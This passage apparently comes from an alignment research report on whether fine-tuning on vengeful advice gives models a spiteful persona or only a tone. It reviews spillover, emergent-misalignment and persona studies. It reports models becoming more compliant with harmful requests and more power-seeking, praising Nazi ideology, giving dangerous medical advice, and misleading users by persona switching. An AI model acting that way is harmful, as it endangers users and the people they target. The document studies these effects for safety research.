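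The opposing argument also starts from the loss, which falls with any change that makes the example replies more probable. When learning any of several features would lower the loss, training tends to pick up the simplest, and tone is simpler than motive. Tone shows in almost every sentence of a furious reply and varies little between replies, and the model can reproduce it without identifying who gets hurt. A motive shows only in the plan, which takes up less of the text and would be different for a cheating husband or a noisy neighbour. A model should therefore learn the tone first, and once the tone and some stock revenge plans have lowered the loss, learning the motive would lower it little further.

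*Shortcut learning in deep neural networks* (2020), by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, is the standard treatment of the general problem. A network can do very well on data like its training data while relying on cues that fail elsewhere. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) mentions an older example from language processing, in which models meant to judge whether one sentence follows from another could often guess the answer from the second sentence alone, because particular words tended to appear with particular labels. The paper also notes that a handful of labelled examples may not distinguish the intended rule from a misleading one. Fifty replies that always combine fury with revenge have the same problem.

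Newer and much larger models still take shortcuts. *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models that answer questions about video clips. On one test, fine-tuning raised a model's accuracy by 17 points when it was given only the text of the question, but did not change its accuracy when it also had the video. The model had come to rely less on the video and more on the question. This happened even though the training data had already been filtered to remove questions that a model could answer without the video. The paper adds that the shortcut may not be a defect from a Bayesian perspective, since the wording did help to predict the answers. The same applies to an angry tone, which is the best clue to how the next vengeful reply will read.

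Assistants also pick up such habits from ordinary training. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Chunky Post-Training* that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google had learned accidental links between format and content. For example, they would reject a true fact if the question came in a certain form. Marks and colleagues report a similar case in which Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, replied that it was incorrect and then corrected itself. They suggest that the model was trying to portray a character who is knowledgeable but also says "No" to simple arithmetic questions. A habit of saying "No" seems enough to explain the reply. If the persona account can explain even this case, it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

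Surface features can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-weight model on risky financial advice until it misbehaved more widely, and then on safe financial advice. Forty safe examples seemed to stop the misbehavior, and a second round of risky advice then had little effect. This apparent resistance depended on the safe answers being much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misbehave again. Any comparison between vengeful and constructive replies could go wrong in the same way, because rants and careful advice rarely have the same length.

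### What counts as simple

A pretrained model has already learned a great deal about vindictive people, which weakens this argument's premise that motive is more complicated than tone. The premise does hold for someone programming a machine from scratch. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning mostly changes the weight of features the model could already extract, and that reliance on shortcuts can survive post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. If "vindictive person" is one of those features, increasing its weight may be as easy as increasing the weight of "angry wording". Marks and colleagues make a similar point by comparison with evolution, which adapted one forelimb into wings, flippers and hands rather than starting again each time.

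Research on emergent misalignment suggests that the broader lesson can even be the simpler one. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that a model can learn a narrow harmful task alone, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. To get a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally, the researchers had to penalise changes to its behaviour in other domains, according to their post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. They also mention a survey in which experts failed to predict emergent misalignment, which is a reason to distrust intuitions about which solutions are simple for a network.

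A reader of that post suggested, as an explanation, that a rule such as "be harmful if the question is medical" requires the model to connect the prompt with the reply, whereas a change of personality applies everywhere. By this reasoning, the model is less likely to learn vengeful advice as a genre, because the genre depends on recognising a grievance. The fifty examples also include no polite replies on unrelated topics, such as kettles, that would teach the model to limit its vengeful replies to grievances. But the explanation doesn't help us decide whether the model learns a rude tone or a vindictive persona, since either could apply everywhere. The harmful training data in that work also consisted of bad advice rather than spite.

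Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation for a different reason. They gave models trained on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice 822 everyday prompts that a malicious assistant could answer harmfully. They also measured each prompt's distance from the training data in the original model's activations. Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful replies, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Changing only the format, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, reduced the misbehaviour by about half. If spite generalises in the same way, training on vengeful advice about colleagues should strongly affect advice about neighbours, but only weakly affect replies to a request for two numbers.

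Li and colleagues then compared these models with ones that had only received a prompt telling them to be evil. The prompted models' evil behavior didn't fade with distance from the fine-tuning data. Its average correlation with distance was −0.08, against −0.75 for the fine-tuned models on the same prompts. They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't give a model a general evil persona. But in one of the four models, Olmo 3.1, the behavior faded about as much in the prompted version (−0.66) as in the fine-tuned one (−0.65). The persona selection model also allows the context to influence which character appears, so it is compatible with a persona that weakens far from its training data. The results do count against the idea that the model has swapped one character for another in every conversation.

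In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to explain why some trained behaviours spread to new contexts and others don't. They propose that a model has a default persona, which influences all its replies, and local personas that appear in particular contexts. They trained two models to show four behaviours unrelated to spite, including mentioning goblins and confirming users' wrong answers. Each training run used one of 15 system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. Behaviours tended to spread to other prompts when the training prompt left the model's activations close to their default state, as "You are a helpful assistant" does. The further the prompt moved the activations from that state, the more the behaviour tended to stay limited to that prompt, with correlations of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

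On this account, training on vengeful advice without a special system prompt should alter the model's default persona, and the behaviour should spread. That favours the view that the model learns a vindictive persona rather than a genre. The inference is shaky because Zhao and colleagues varied the system prompt, not the topic. Their experiment doesn't show whether a complaint in the user's message can also serve as a context that keeps the behaviour from spreading.

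The disagreement is therefore about how readily a given model can amplify "vindictive person" compared with "angry wording" or "advice column". This is an empirical question that general appeals to simplicity cannot settle. The surface-style and persona theories were about equally good at predicting which traits would change together in the experiments of Hunter and colleagues. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) offers some hope of better predictions, as it finds that a persona's frequency outside its training topic often varies regularly with its frequency inside it.

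### Playing a part and having a motive

Suppose the tests show that the fine-tuned model shortchanges employees even when it loses something by doing so. It may still seem odd to say that the model really wants them to suffer, and people may object to saying so for different reasons.

On one view, spite is nothing more than a pattern of reliably choosing harm across many situations, even when the chooser has to give something up and has nothing else to gain. The weight b in the earlier utility formula summarises those choices and doesn't refer to a separate inner cause. An advantage of this view is that we already apply it to people when we call a colleague spiteful because of what he keeps doing. It also handles partial cases, since a model that harms only supposed wrongdoers has a real but narrower trait, much as a man can be generous only to his family. Choosing harm "for its own sake"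 then means continuing to choose it after the tester has removed every other reason to.

Alternatively, a played role may differ from a motive even when both produce the same behaviour for a while. *LLMs roleplay characters* explains the difference with two analogies. The persona might relate to the underlying model as a personality relates to brain chemistry, in which case it makes no sense to ask what the model wants. Or the persona might be like a character played by an improvising actor who has aims of his own. The actor may have the character pass up an obvious chance to get what the character wants, because taking it would end the play too early.

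These analogies lead to different predictions, which a tester could check by offering the model a choice between a theatrical revenge that will clearly fail and a dull administrative one that will work. An actor playing a vengeful man wants a good scene, so he should choose the theatrical revenge. An agent with a spiteful motive wants the victim to be worse off, so it should choose the dull one, and look for another plan that works if the tester blocks it. Models with emergent misalignment seem closer to the actor in this respect. *LLMs roleplay characters* calls them cartoonishly evil and observes that they don't cleverly manipulate people to gain power. However, a spiteful model that lacked skill could give the same impression.

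A model may cause harm without adopting a character who intends it. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If training rewards the model for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to switch to Bob whenever they come up. This would mislead the user, though neither Alice nor Bob ever lies. Similarly, a model might switch to a harsh but sincere disciplinarian whenever a request concerns junior staff. The juniors would do badly every time, even though no spiteful persona was involved.

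A role's preferences probably also affect text outside that role's own lines. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that was about to reveal the result of a coin flip. Heads meant a probability puzzle, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's, yet it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many variants of this test, the pretrained version gave the two outcomes roughly equal chances. So preferences that post-training gives the Assistant can affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. But those preferences came from a very large amount of training, and fifty vengeful replies might not affect the model as broadly.

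A commenter on the Center on Long-Term Risk's case for persona research argues that current models are no longer neutral simulators. Reinforcement learning on long tasks lets a model see the results of its own actions, which should encourage a central character that it treats as "I", though it can still play others. Fine-tuning on advice provides no such feedback. But if the commenter is right, the effect of fine-tuning may depend largely on whether the vengeful replies change that central character or add another one the model can play.

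One possible reply is that the difference between real and acted spite doesn't matter to the victims. In the discussion below *Concrete research ideas on AI personas*, a commenter considers AI systems that talk as if training had traumatised them. The commenter argues that a sufficiently intelligent agent that behaves like a traumatised person is potentially dangerous whether the trauma is real, imagined or acted out, so only the effects matter. The same argument applies to spite, because an employee who gets £100 of the £1,000 is equally badly off whether the model disliked her or was playing a character.

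The distinction between a role and a motive seems not to matter for assessing damage already done, but it may still be useful because the two may respond differently to attempts to stop them. One would expect a model that is only playing a role to stop when told to. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on a trait other than spite. They trained a small model to accept harmful requests, and it then accepted all of them. When a system prompt told it to refuse, it still accepted 26%, while the original model accepted none under the same instruction.

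## What happened when models were trained to be spiteful

After training each model, Hunter, Terry and their four co-authors checked whether spiteful examples produced spiteful replies and also measured 23 other traits. They call a change in one trait after training on another "spillover". The study grew out of SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. In early 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) led a SPAR project on how trained traits generalise, and its *Summer Update 2026* lists June Hunter among its summer fellows.

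### The models and the four methods

The three models were Qwen3.5-9B, which is trained as an assistant, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which is the same model without that training, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The 24 traits include narcissism, punitiveness and power-seeking, but also cooperation, care for animals and a preference for rule-based ethics. For each trait, the researchers generated questions from a set of starting scenarios and gave each question two reference answers, one showing the trait strongly and one weakly. They used 50 questions for training and at least 100 for testing.

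They then tried to raise each trait in up to four ways:

- A system prompt told the model to show the trait. They used this only on the two finished assistants.
- In-context learning put eight example questions and answers in front of the test question. They used this only on the two Qwen models.
- SFT trained the model on the 50 answers that showed the trait strongly.
- Reinforcement learning let the model write its own answers and rewarded those that the judge scored highly.

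The reinforcement learning used GRPO, which has a model write several replies to the same prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more probable. Each step used ten prompts with eight replies each, so the judge scored at most 1,200 replies per run of up to 15 steps. Training stopped early once the average reward had been at least 0.85 for two consecutive steps.

A few dozen examples, or a paragraph of instructions, were enough to produce spitefulness, and no failures were reported for any method or model. SFT did fail to make Qwen3.5-9B or Nemotron noticeably more agreeable or more caring towards the user, perhaps because both models were already close to the top of the scale.

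### What the spiteful replies contained

The paper includes none of its spitefulness questions or replies, so it is unclear to what extent they are emotionally charged advice. They might be furious letters to people with grievances or cold decisions to ruin a rival's chances, and a model would learn different things from each. The results below are about text that an LLM judge rated as spiteful, which may or may not resemble the fifty replies about stolen work.

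To keep other traits out, the researchers had a question rewritten only if its answers differed too much on more than one unintended trait, and they kept the rewrite with the least contamination. They then generated new questions, using the surviving ones as examples, until each set was back to its full size. They had also checked that each judge returned no score when a question and answer were unrelated to the trait it scored.

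This filter has two gaps that matter for spite. A question could pass with a large difference on one unintended trait, so replies that were all punitive as well as spiteful might have stayed in. The filter could also catch only the 24 traits that the study measured. None of these is anger or hostile wording, though agreeableness and neuroticism are close, so the procedure would not have flagged it if every spiteful reply was also furious.

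The first stage of the two-stage judge discards replies that give too little evidence about the trait, which may bias the average towards replies that put an attitude into words. For example, if a manager asks for two numbers and the model answers "500, 500", the judge may discard the reply, while a paragraph of contempt would give it enough evidence to score. A second judge made the same decision to keep or discard for 98% of replies, but both judges could easily share this bias.

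### Reading a logit-z score

The study reports every change in a unit called logit-z. The judge's scores run from 0 to 100, and a rise from 2 to 8 means more than a rise from 50 to 56, because the behaviour has become four times as strong. Log-odds take account of this. For a score q, written as a fraction between 0 and 1,

logit(q) = ln(q / (1 − q)).

The "z" refers to dividing by a standard deviation s, which puts traits with widely scattered scores and traits with tightly bunched ones on a common scale. In outline, the spillover from trait A to trait B is

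S(A → B) = [logit(q_B after training on A) − logit(q_B before)] / s.

Suppose training raises a model's average spitefulness from 20 to 50, and s is 1.5. The log-odds rise from −1.39 to 0, so the change in logit-z is 1.39 / 1.5, or about +0.92. A rise from 2 to 8 takes the log-odds from −3.89 to −2.44, a logit-z change of about +0.97. The second change is slightly larger in logit-z, although most readers of the transcripts would be far more alarmed by the first.

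We can't tell how a model behaves from a logit-z figure alone. With the same invented s, a change of +1.2 could raise a score from 2 to 11 or from 30 to 72.

### What changed along with spite

The table gives the SFT results that bear most on spite. They seem to be averages over the three models.

| Trained trait | Measured trait | Change (logit-z) |
|---|---|---|
| Spitefulness | Compliance with harmful requests | +1.2 |
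| Spitefulness | Punitiveness | +0.65 |
| Spitefulness | Power-seeking | +0.43 |
| Narcissism | Spitefulness | −0.05 |
| Resource acquisition | Spitefulness | −0.17 |
| Power-seeking | Spitefulness | +0.12 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +0.56 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |

Compliance with harmful requests looks like the best evidence that the models learned more than a tone. The test prompts request help with harming, sabotaging or retaliating against a particular person or group, and the judge looks for help that the user could act on. A model that had only become rude could insult the user and still refuse. A system prompt written to increase compliance failed to do so in both finished assistants, yet fifty spiteful replies increased it as a side effect.

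But someone who wants help retaliating against a named person is asking for roughly what a vengeful advice-giver offers unasked. A model that had learned only the genre of heated advice, or had learned to treat users as wanting their anger endorsed, would probably comply too. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that some of their traits are inherently related, and that they count effects within a trait's own domain as spillover, along with real generalisation. Some of the +1.2 may therefore be the trained behaviour itself.

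A change in style could also explain why the model complies with requests it would once have refused. Refusals use stock wording, and an assistant that opens with an apology usually goes on to refuse. If the spiteful training replies lack such an opening where the original assistant would have hedged or declined, training makes the opening less likely, and the model may then help by default. Losing this habit of speech would have harmful consequences even if the model had no new wish to harm anyone.

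The rise in punitiveness is hard to interpret. The paper's appendix describes the punitiveness test as a renamed test of "harm-elaboration", which might mean dwelling on harm more than wanting wrongdoers punished. Training on cooperation also raised punitiveness by almost exactly as much as training on spite did. It raised harmful compliance by about two-thirds as much, and lowered agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each. So a model can show much of this pattern after training on text that nobody meant to be malicious. Perhaps the cooperative replies recommend firm treatment of people who cheat.

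The 0.43 rise in power-seeking fits the persona reading better. Revenge advice doesn't normally tell anyone to gather influence, so the rise suggests that the model picked up a trait associated with spite in people. But the effect is modest, and a domineering tone could still have raised the judge's scores.

### The effects ran mostly one way

Training on power-seeking hardly made the model more spiteful, even if training on spite makes a model more power-seeking. Training on narcissism or resource acquisition left spite unchanged or slightly lower. The increases forecast from human psychology were between +0.3 and +0.6 for all three.

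Training models to be spiteful made them more power-seeking, but training them to seek power had little effect on their spitefulness. Hunter and colleagues describe spitefulness as "downstream" of these dark traits, which, taken literally, would imply the opposite pattern.

The persona account can partly explain this asymmetry. Suppose that half of the speakers a model can simulate seek power, 5% are spiteful, and 4% are both. Learning that a speaker is spiteful raises the chance that he seeks power from 50% to 80%, a change of 1.39 in log-odds. Learning that he seeks power raises the chance that he is spiteful only from 5% to 8%, a change of 0.50. Evidence of a rare trait can therefore shift the odds of a common one much more than the reverse. But both changes are positive, so this doesn't explain why training on narcissism or resource acquisition failed to raise spite at all.

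The strength of the training may also explain part of the difference. Across the study's successful runs, the average side effect was about a quarter as large as the effect on the trained trait, and it tended to grow with that effect. If the spitefulness runs changed their target trait more than the narcissism runs did, they would also have had larger side effects. Each run used only one random seed, so the difference between +0.43 and +0.12 could also be partly due to chance.

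Spite training also changed reasoning style much more than training on that style changed spite. Reasoning style here means whether a model weighs how likely and how serious different outcomes are, or fixes on the worst or most vivid one. The text of the paper doesn't state whether spite training made models weigh outcomes more or less carefully. Less careful weighing would fit the tone hypothesis, since an angry letter tends to dwell on one offence and ignore the odds. More careful weighing would suggest replies that plan revenge, which is closer to the deliberate spite that Marcus and colleagues found in people. Either way, the change may come from how the example replies are written and not from a motive.

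Training on virtue ethics, the view that right action is what a person of good character would do, raised spitefulness by 0.56, more than training on any of the three dark traits did. General side effects of fine-tuning are an unlikely explanation, because the dark-trait runs barely changed spitefulness. My guess is that moral language explains the increase. Replies about character tend to call people cowardly, dishonest or weak, and a judge may mistake contempt for a person's character for ill will towards the person. Learning to judge character may instead make a model more willing to see people suffer for their faults. We can't tell which explanation is right from the spitefulness score alone.

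### How much any fine-tuning would do

Fine-tuning can change behaviour unrelated to the training data. *The Effect of Fine-Tuning on Language Model Toxicity* reports that small amounts of low-rank training on harmless data significantly altered how toxic Gemma, Llama and Phi models were. If a bad trait increases after training on spiteful data, researchers therefore need to compare the model with one trained on other data before attributing the increase to the spite.

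Hunter and colleagues made two such comparisons. For the first, they built three neutral datasets the same way as the others but without targeting any trait, and trained a copy of each model on each dataset. In Qwen3.5-9B, these neutral fine-tunes moved traits about half as much as typical spillover did.

The other comparison uses the remaining trained models as controls. To estimate how far trait B would have moved whatever the target, the researchers average the spillover onto B from every trait except A and B themselves:

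drift(A → B) = mean of S(A′ → B) over all A′ other than A and B.

For spite and harmful compliance, average drift is how much more a model complied with harmful requests, on average, after training on traits such as narcissism, cooperation and certainty.

In Qwen3.5-9B, drift raised harmful compliance by 0.56 and the neutral fine-tunes raised it by 0.15. Subtracting one or the other from the +1.2 leaves about 0.6 or 1.05, and the true remainder could lie between these figures or a little outside them. The estimate is rough because the +1.2 seems to be an average over three models while the controls come from one, but a good part of the effect appears to remain. Subtracting drift probably removes too much, because the other trained traits include power-seeking and punitiveness, which may raise compliance for reasons similar to those for spite. The neutral fine-tunes may be too weak a control,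 because their questions presumably gave the model no occasion to refuse, so they don't test whether the spiteful replies trained the refusals away.

Qwen3.5-9B drifted back towards its base model. Across the 24 traits, the drift had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the difference between Qwen3.5-9B-Base and the finished assistant. The correlation was still 0.72 after the researchers allowed for a general shift towards the middle of the scale. Fine-tuning on almost anything made this model claim sentience more often and care less about the user. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning undoes some of the character that assistant training gave the model.

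A model that helps a user take revenge after spite training hasn't necessarily become malicious. Its courtesy and caution as an assistant are a thin layer over a model trained on all kinds of internet writing, and fine-tuning on fifty replies of almost any sort may wear some of that layer away. The base model can help test this explanation because it has no assistant training to lose. If spite training increased its compliance as much as it increased the finished Qwen model's, loss of assistant training couldn't fully explain the effect. An average over models can't show whether that happened.

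### The writer and the training method

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the example replies, so the models may have picked up some of its general character along with the intended trait. To see how large such an influence can be, the researchers used an earlier version of their tests and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on replies from three other models that had not been told to show any trait. When the model that wrote the replies scored higher than Llama on a trait, Llama's score usually rose after training. The correlation between the initial gap in scores and the change in Llama's score was 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for gpt-4.1-mini. For Nemotron it was 0.38, no better than chance.

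This probably doesn't explain the harmful compliance. Sonnet is presumably less likely than a nine-billion-parameter model to help with sabotage, so its influence should reduce compliance. Its influence could matter more for reasoning style and moral language, where many of a model's habits could transfer. Sonnet was also prompted to write spitefully, which may have changed which habits transferred.

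Reinforcement learning avoids the problem, because the model learns from its own replies. If the side effects of training for spite came from the trait itself, they should look much the same under both methods. Across all the traits, though, the side effects under SFT and under reinforcement learning had a rank correlation of only 0.42. By comparison, the side effects of SFT in one model had a correlation of 0.71 with those in the other models trained on the same data. The side effects thus seem to depend at least as much on the replies and the training method as on the model.

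The one-way effects also look different under reinforcement learning. Spillover from trait A to trait B correlated fairly well with spillover from B to A under reinforcement learning (0.56), but poorly under SFT (0.18). These correlations cover all the traits, not just spite. Still, they make it less likely that spite has a fixed place above or below the other dark traits, and more likely that the lopsided SFT results are partly due to the content of the fifty replies.

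Reinforcement learning isn't a reliable test of motive either, because the reward came from the same judge that later measured the result. If that judge gives high spite scores to fury, reinforcement learning would reward fury directly, and the model would then score as spiteful on the final test. SFT on calm examples might still teach a calm kind of spite.

System prompts came closest to SFT, with a correlation of 0.58. A system prompt can make a model play a character without changing its weights. SFT resembled system prompting more than it resembled reinforcement learning. This gives some support to the view that fifty examples mainly select a character the model could already play, though that character may still be shallow.

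### The traits that moved together

Hunter and colleagues also asked whether a few underlying factors could explain which traits rise and fall together. They treated each altered model like a person who had taken a personality test, which gave 73 to 89 test-takers for each of the three original models. They first subtracted each method's average spillover, so drift common to all of a method's runs shouldn't produce a factor. They then used exploratory factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that would reproduce the correlations between the answers. A trait's loading on a factor shows how closely the two are tied, from −1 to 1.

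Three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the 19 traits they included:

- The first joins narcissism (+0.86), claims of superintelligence, appetite for risk and power-seeking (+0.81). Sycophancy belongs here too, at +0.73.
- The second has agreeableness (+0.88) and care for the user (+0.83) at one end, and punitiveness (−0.68), spitefulness (−0.44) and neuroticism (−0.43) at the other.
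- The third joins honesty and humility (+0.92), cooperation and rule-based ethics.

All three models produced nearly the same factors, with a similarity of at least 0.92 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and shuffled data rarely exceeded 0.58. But the pattern depends on pooling all four methods. The SFT runs that raised a trait supported only one or two factors by themselves.

Spite was therefore associated more with a lack of warmth than with ambition. That fits a cold or hostile persona, but it fits a hostile tone equally well, because a judge rates agreeableness and care for the user largely from how a reply is phrased. Sycophancy loads on a different factor, which is weak evidence against the idea that vengeful models merely endorse what users feel. Spitefulness is also only weakly related to the second factor. Its loading of −0.44 means that the factor explains about a fifth of its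 variation (0.44², or 0.19), compared with more than three-quarters for agreeableness.

Virtue ethics is again an exception. It loads at +0.50 on the second factor, at the warm end, so training on it should have made models less spiteful. It made them more spiteful instead, which suggests that the fifty replies expressed something besides the trait they were labeled with, as the researchers warn.

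### Style and persona as forecasts

The study also tested the two main explanations more formally. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the questions, system prompts and judge rubrics for all 24 traits, but none of the results, and asked it to predict the whole table of SFT spillovers. They gave it no theory in two conditions and told it to assume a different theory in each of the others. Under the surface-style theory, SFT teaches warmth, hedging, refusal wording and length, and another trait's score changes when its judge happens to respond to those features. Under the persona theory, SFT shifts the assistant along a few trait directions learned in pretraining, and each test's score changes according to how sensitive the test is to those directions.

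Claude's best forecasts used either a theory about hidden traces of the writer model or no theory, and their rank correlation with the results was only about 0.35. The forecast from human psychology reached 0.32, and the models' predictions of their own changes reached 0.24. Drift reached 0.58 without taking the trained trait into account, though it used measured results from other runs, which Claude couldn't see. Even allowing for that advantage, the comparison shows that the theories explain little so far.

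The human-psychology forecast did much better on the part of the table showing how spite training affected other traits, where its predictions correlated with the results at 0.63. For the effects of other training on spite, the correlation was −0.26. A model trained on spite changes in somewhat the same ways that a spiteful person would differ from other people. This is the study's most encouraging result for the persona view, but it rests on one row of predictions, and a hostile tone would push many of the same scores in the same directions.

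Training on certainty, meaning confident statements with little hedging, lowered agreeableness by 2.2, nearly twice the effect of spite on harmful compliance. The forecast was roughly no change, making this one of its large misses. The result supports the explanation that fine-tuning changes only style, because blunt replies probably read as disagreeable even when the speaker means no harm.

An open contest on similar data didn't clearly distinguish between the theories either. In *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover*, megasilverfist (2026), a member of the research team, reports that an outside entry called Quine scored 0.36, or 0.28 if the cells it left blank count as predictions of no change. Under the second scoring method, predictions based on human psychology scored highest, at 0.30, and the theory that models learn the simplest feature of the data, such as tone or format,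 tied for last at 0.19. The maximum possible score was 0.85.

That result counts against the simplest version of the tone hypothesis, but Claude may have applied the theory badly. To apply it well, Claude would have had to guess how one judge responds to hedging, warmth or insults across thousands of replies. The researchers conclude that the persona selection model is "directionally correct" but far from complete, because it doesn't explain why the training method matters so much. Their data allow style a larger role than that conclusion suggests. Both theories predict that spiteful replies will make a model less agreeable and more punitive, and none of the 24 traits measures whether the model would also sabotage someone while staying polite.

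## Training experiments that separate tone from content

The fifty vengeful replies are all furious, so researchers can't tell whether the fury or the revenge changed a model trained on them. They could separate the two by writing four replies to each grievance, one for every combination of calm or furious tone with constructive or vengeful advice, and training a fresh copy of the model on each of the four sets. All the copies would see the same fifty questions. The replies should also be about equally long, because a difference in length was enough to produce a misleading result in Rao and colleagues' experiments.

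The outcome has to be something that an angry tone can't inflate. One could ask each copy to draw up rotas and divide bonuses, and count how often it leaves a blameless person worse off for no reason. Invented results might look like this:

| Tone of the training replies | Constructive advice | Vengeful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 4% | 20% |
| Furious | 8% | 36% |

The main effect of tone is the average difference that fury makes, and the main effect of content is the average difference that vengeful advice makes. The interaction is how much more difference fury makes when the advice is vengeful:

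tone = [(8 − 4) + (36 − 20)] / 2 = 10 points

content = [(20 − 4) + (36 − 8)] / 2 = 22 points

interaction = (36 − 20) − (8 − 4) = 12 points

Comparing only the copy trained on furious, vengeful advice with the one trained on calm, constructive advice would show a rise of 32 points. Results from the other two copies show that vengeful advice alone accounts for 16 of those points, fury alone accounts for 4, and the remaining 12 appear only when the two are combined. The main effect of tone, 10 points, obscures this interaction because it averages the 4 points fury adds when the advice is constructive and the 16 it adds when the advice is vengeful.

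The size of the interaction between tone and content also depends on the unit. Fury raises the odds of harm from 0.042 to 0.087 when the advice is constructive, and from 0.25 to 0.56 when it is vengeful. Because the odds roughly double in both cases, the interaction almost disappears in log-odds, which Hunter and colleagues' scores are based on. Reports that anger makes vengeful advice more dangerous should therefore state the unit.

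If the model had learned only wording, all four percentages would be about the same, no matter how furious two of the copies sounded. If training on calm, vengeful replies did as much damage as training on furious, vengeful ones, the anger would be irrelevant to the harm. If training on furious but constructive replies were enough to produce unfair rotas, the model would have picked up a hostile character from tone alone.

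No experiment seems to have trained all four copies on vengeful advice. Existing studies cover the cells separately and use other kinds of tone and harm. They also use different models and judges, so their numbers can't go directly into the formulas.

### Coarse or borrowed style with harmless content

The model most similar to the furious, constructive copy is one trained to swear. In *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a researcher asked Llama 3.1 8B to explain topics picked at random from Wikipedia's article titles. Another model rewrote the answers with frequent swearing but the same facts. Two models checked the rewrites and rejected any that insulted the reader or added speculation, which left about 2,000. The researcher trained one copy of Llama on the rewrites and another on ordinary answers, then tested both with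 questions that earlier researchers had used to detect emergent misalignment, such as how the model responds when a user offers to grant it a wish or is bored.

The automatic judge penalised swearing. When the model gave the bored user a foul-mouthed description of the Svalbard seed vault, the judge scored it 10 out of 100 for alignment with human values. The researcher switched to another judge and told it that profanity was acceptable, but it still marked down harmless replies, especially gruff or sassy ones. So the researcher read the 75 replies that the judge had rated worst, and found ten that were clearly malicious and two that were merely selfish. The copy trained on ordinary answers produced no malicious replies.

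Most, but not all, of the replies the judge flagged were therefore false alarms. In one low-rated reply, the model wrote that it wished to be told the name and address of a woman who had left the speaker. Nothing in a sweary encyclopaedia article resembles that. The researcher thinks all the flagged replies sound like someone who swears a lot, and that even the harmful ones are closer to an unpleasant person than to a cartoon villain.

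Ten replies is a small number, and the 75 were only the worst-rated part of the output, so ten in 75 is not the overall rate of harm. The experiment also tested profanity, which is not the same as anger. Its filter removed hostility towards the reader, but a furious reply about a colleague contains plenty of hostility even when its advice is sound. The experiment may therefore understate the effect of a furious tone.

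A fellow on the Center on Long-Term Risk's summer programme tried a more recognisable style. GPT-4o-mini rewrote 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the Victorian naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. It also labelled almost all of the rewritten excerpts politically neutral. After training on them, GPT-4.1 gave significantly more authoritarian answers to the political compass test, a questionnaire about political opinions. When half of the training texts were unaltered excerpts, the shift was smaller but persisted.

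This is good evidence that training a model on a style can change more than its style. But this style belongs to one famous man, whose opinions the model knows from pretraining. An angry tone isn't specific to one kind of person, since both a bully and a loyal friend can sound furious.

The experiment also needs a comparison with some other forceful style, as a study of sports preferences shows. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one version of a model to prefer coastal teams and another to prefer Southern teams, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both moved well away from the original model's political beliefs, but usually in similar ways. If Terry had trained only the Southern version, its shift might have looked like the effect of Southern tastes.

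### Harmful content in a calm tone

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, removed tone almost entirely by training GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every reply was code with a security flaw and no comment or explanation. On a set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. For example, it praised Nazi ideology and suggested that a bored user try expired medicines. The original model never gave misaligned answers to these questions. Training on secure code had no similar effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the prompts asked for it.

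Betley and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on a dataset that contained only numbers. A model instructed to be evil had continued number sequences, often with numbers that have bad associations, such as 666 and 911. They left the instructions out of the training data, but GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers, mostly when the test question had the same format as the training data. Training on sequences from a model without such instructions had almost no effect. Emergent misalignment therefore doesn't require training data with a tone of voice, since lists of numbers have none.

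They also trained a base model, which has had no assistant training, on the insecure code. This model gave misaligned answers at a high rate when the questions appeared inside code, while a base model trained on secure code did not. For insecure code, at least, losing the good behavior learned in assistant training can't fully explain the misalignment.

The comparison between spiteful models and models trained on insecure code has limits, though. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. In the experiments of Hunter and colleagues, greater compliance with harmful requests was one of the largest side effects of training on spiteful replies. In that respect, the spiteful models look more like another group that Betley and colleagues trained to stop refusing, which complied with harmful requests but did not become broadly misaligned.

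Training on bad advice is closer to this report's question than training on insecure code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes models trained on harmful medical, financial or sports advice given in reply to innocent questions. The advice sounds like any other helpful reply. One example tells a parent whose child has swallowed bleach to give the child three tablespoons of vinegar. After this training, Qwen 32B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions between 18% and 39% of the time, and fewer than 1% of its replies were incoherent. A related Qwen model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time, and a third of its replies were incoherent.

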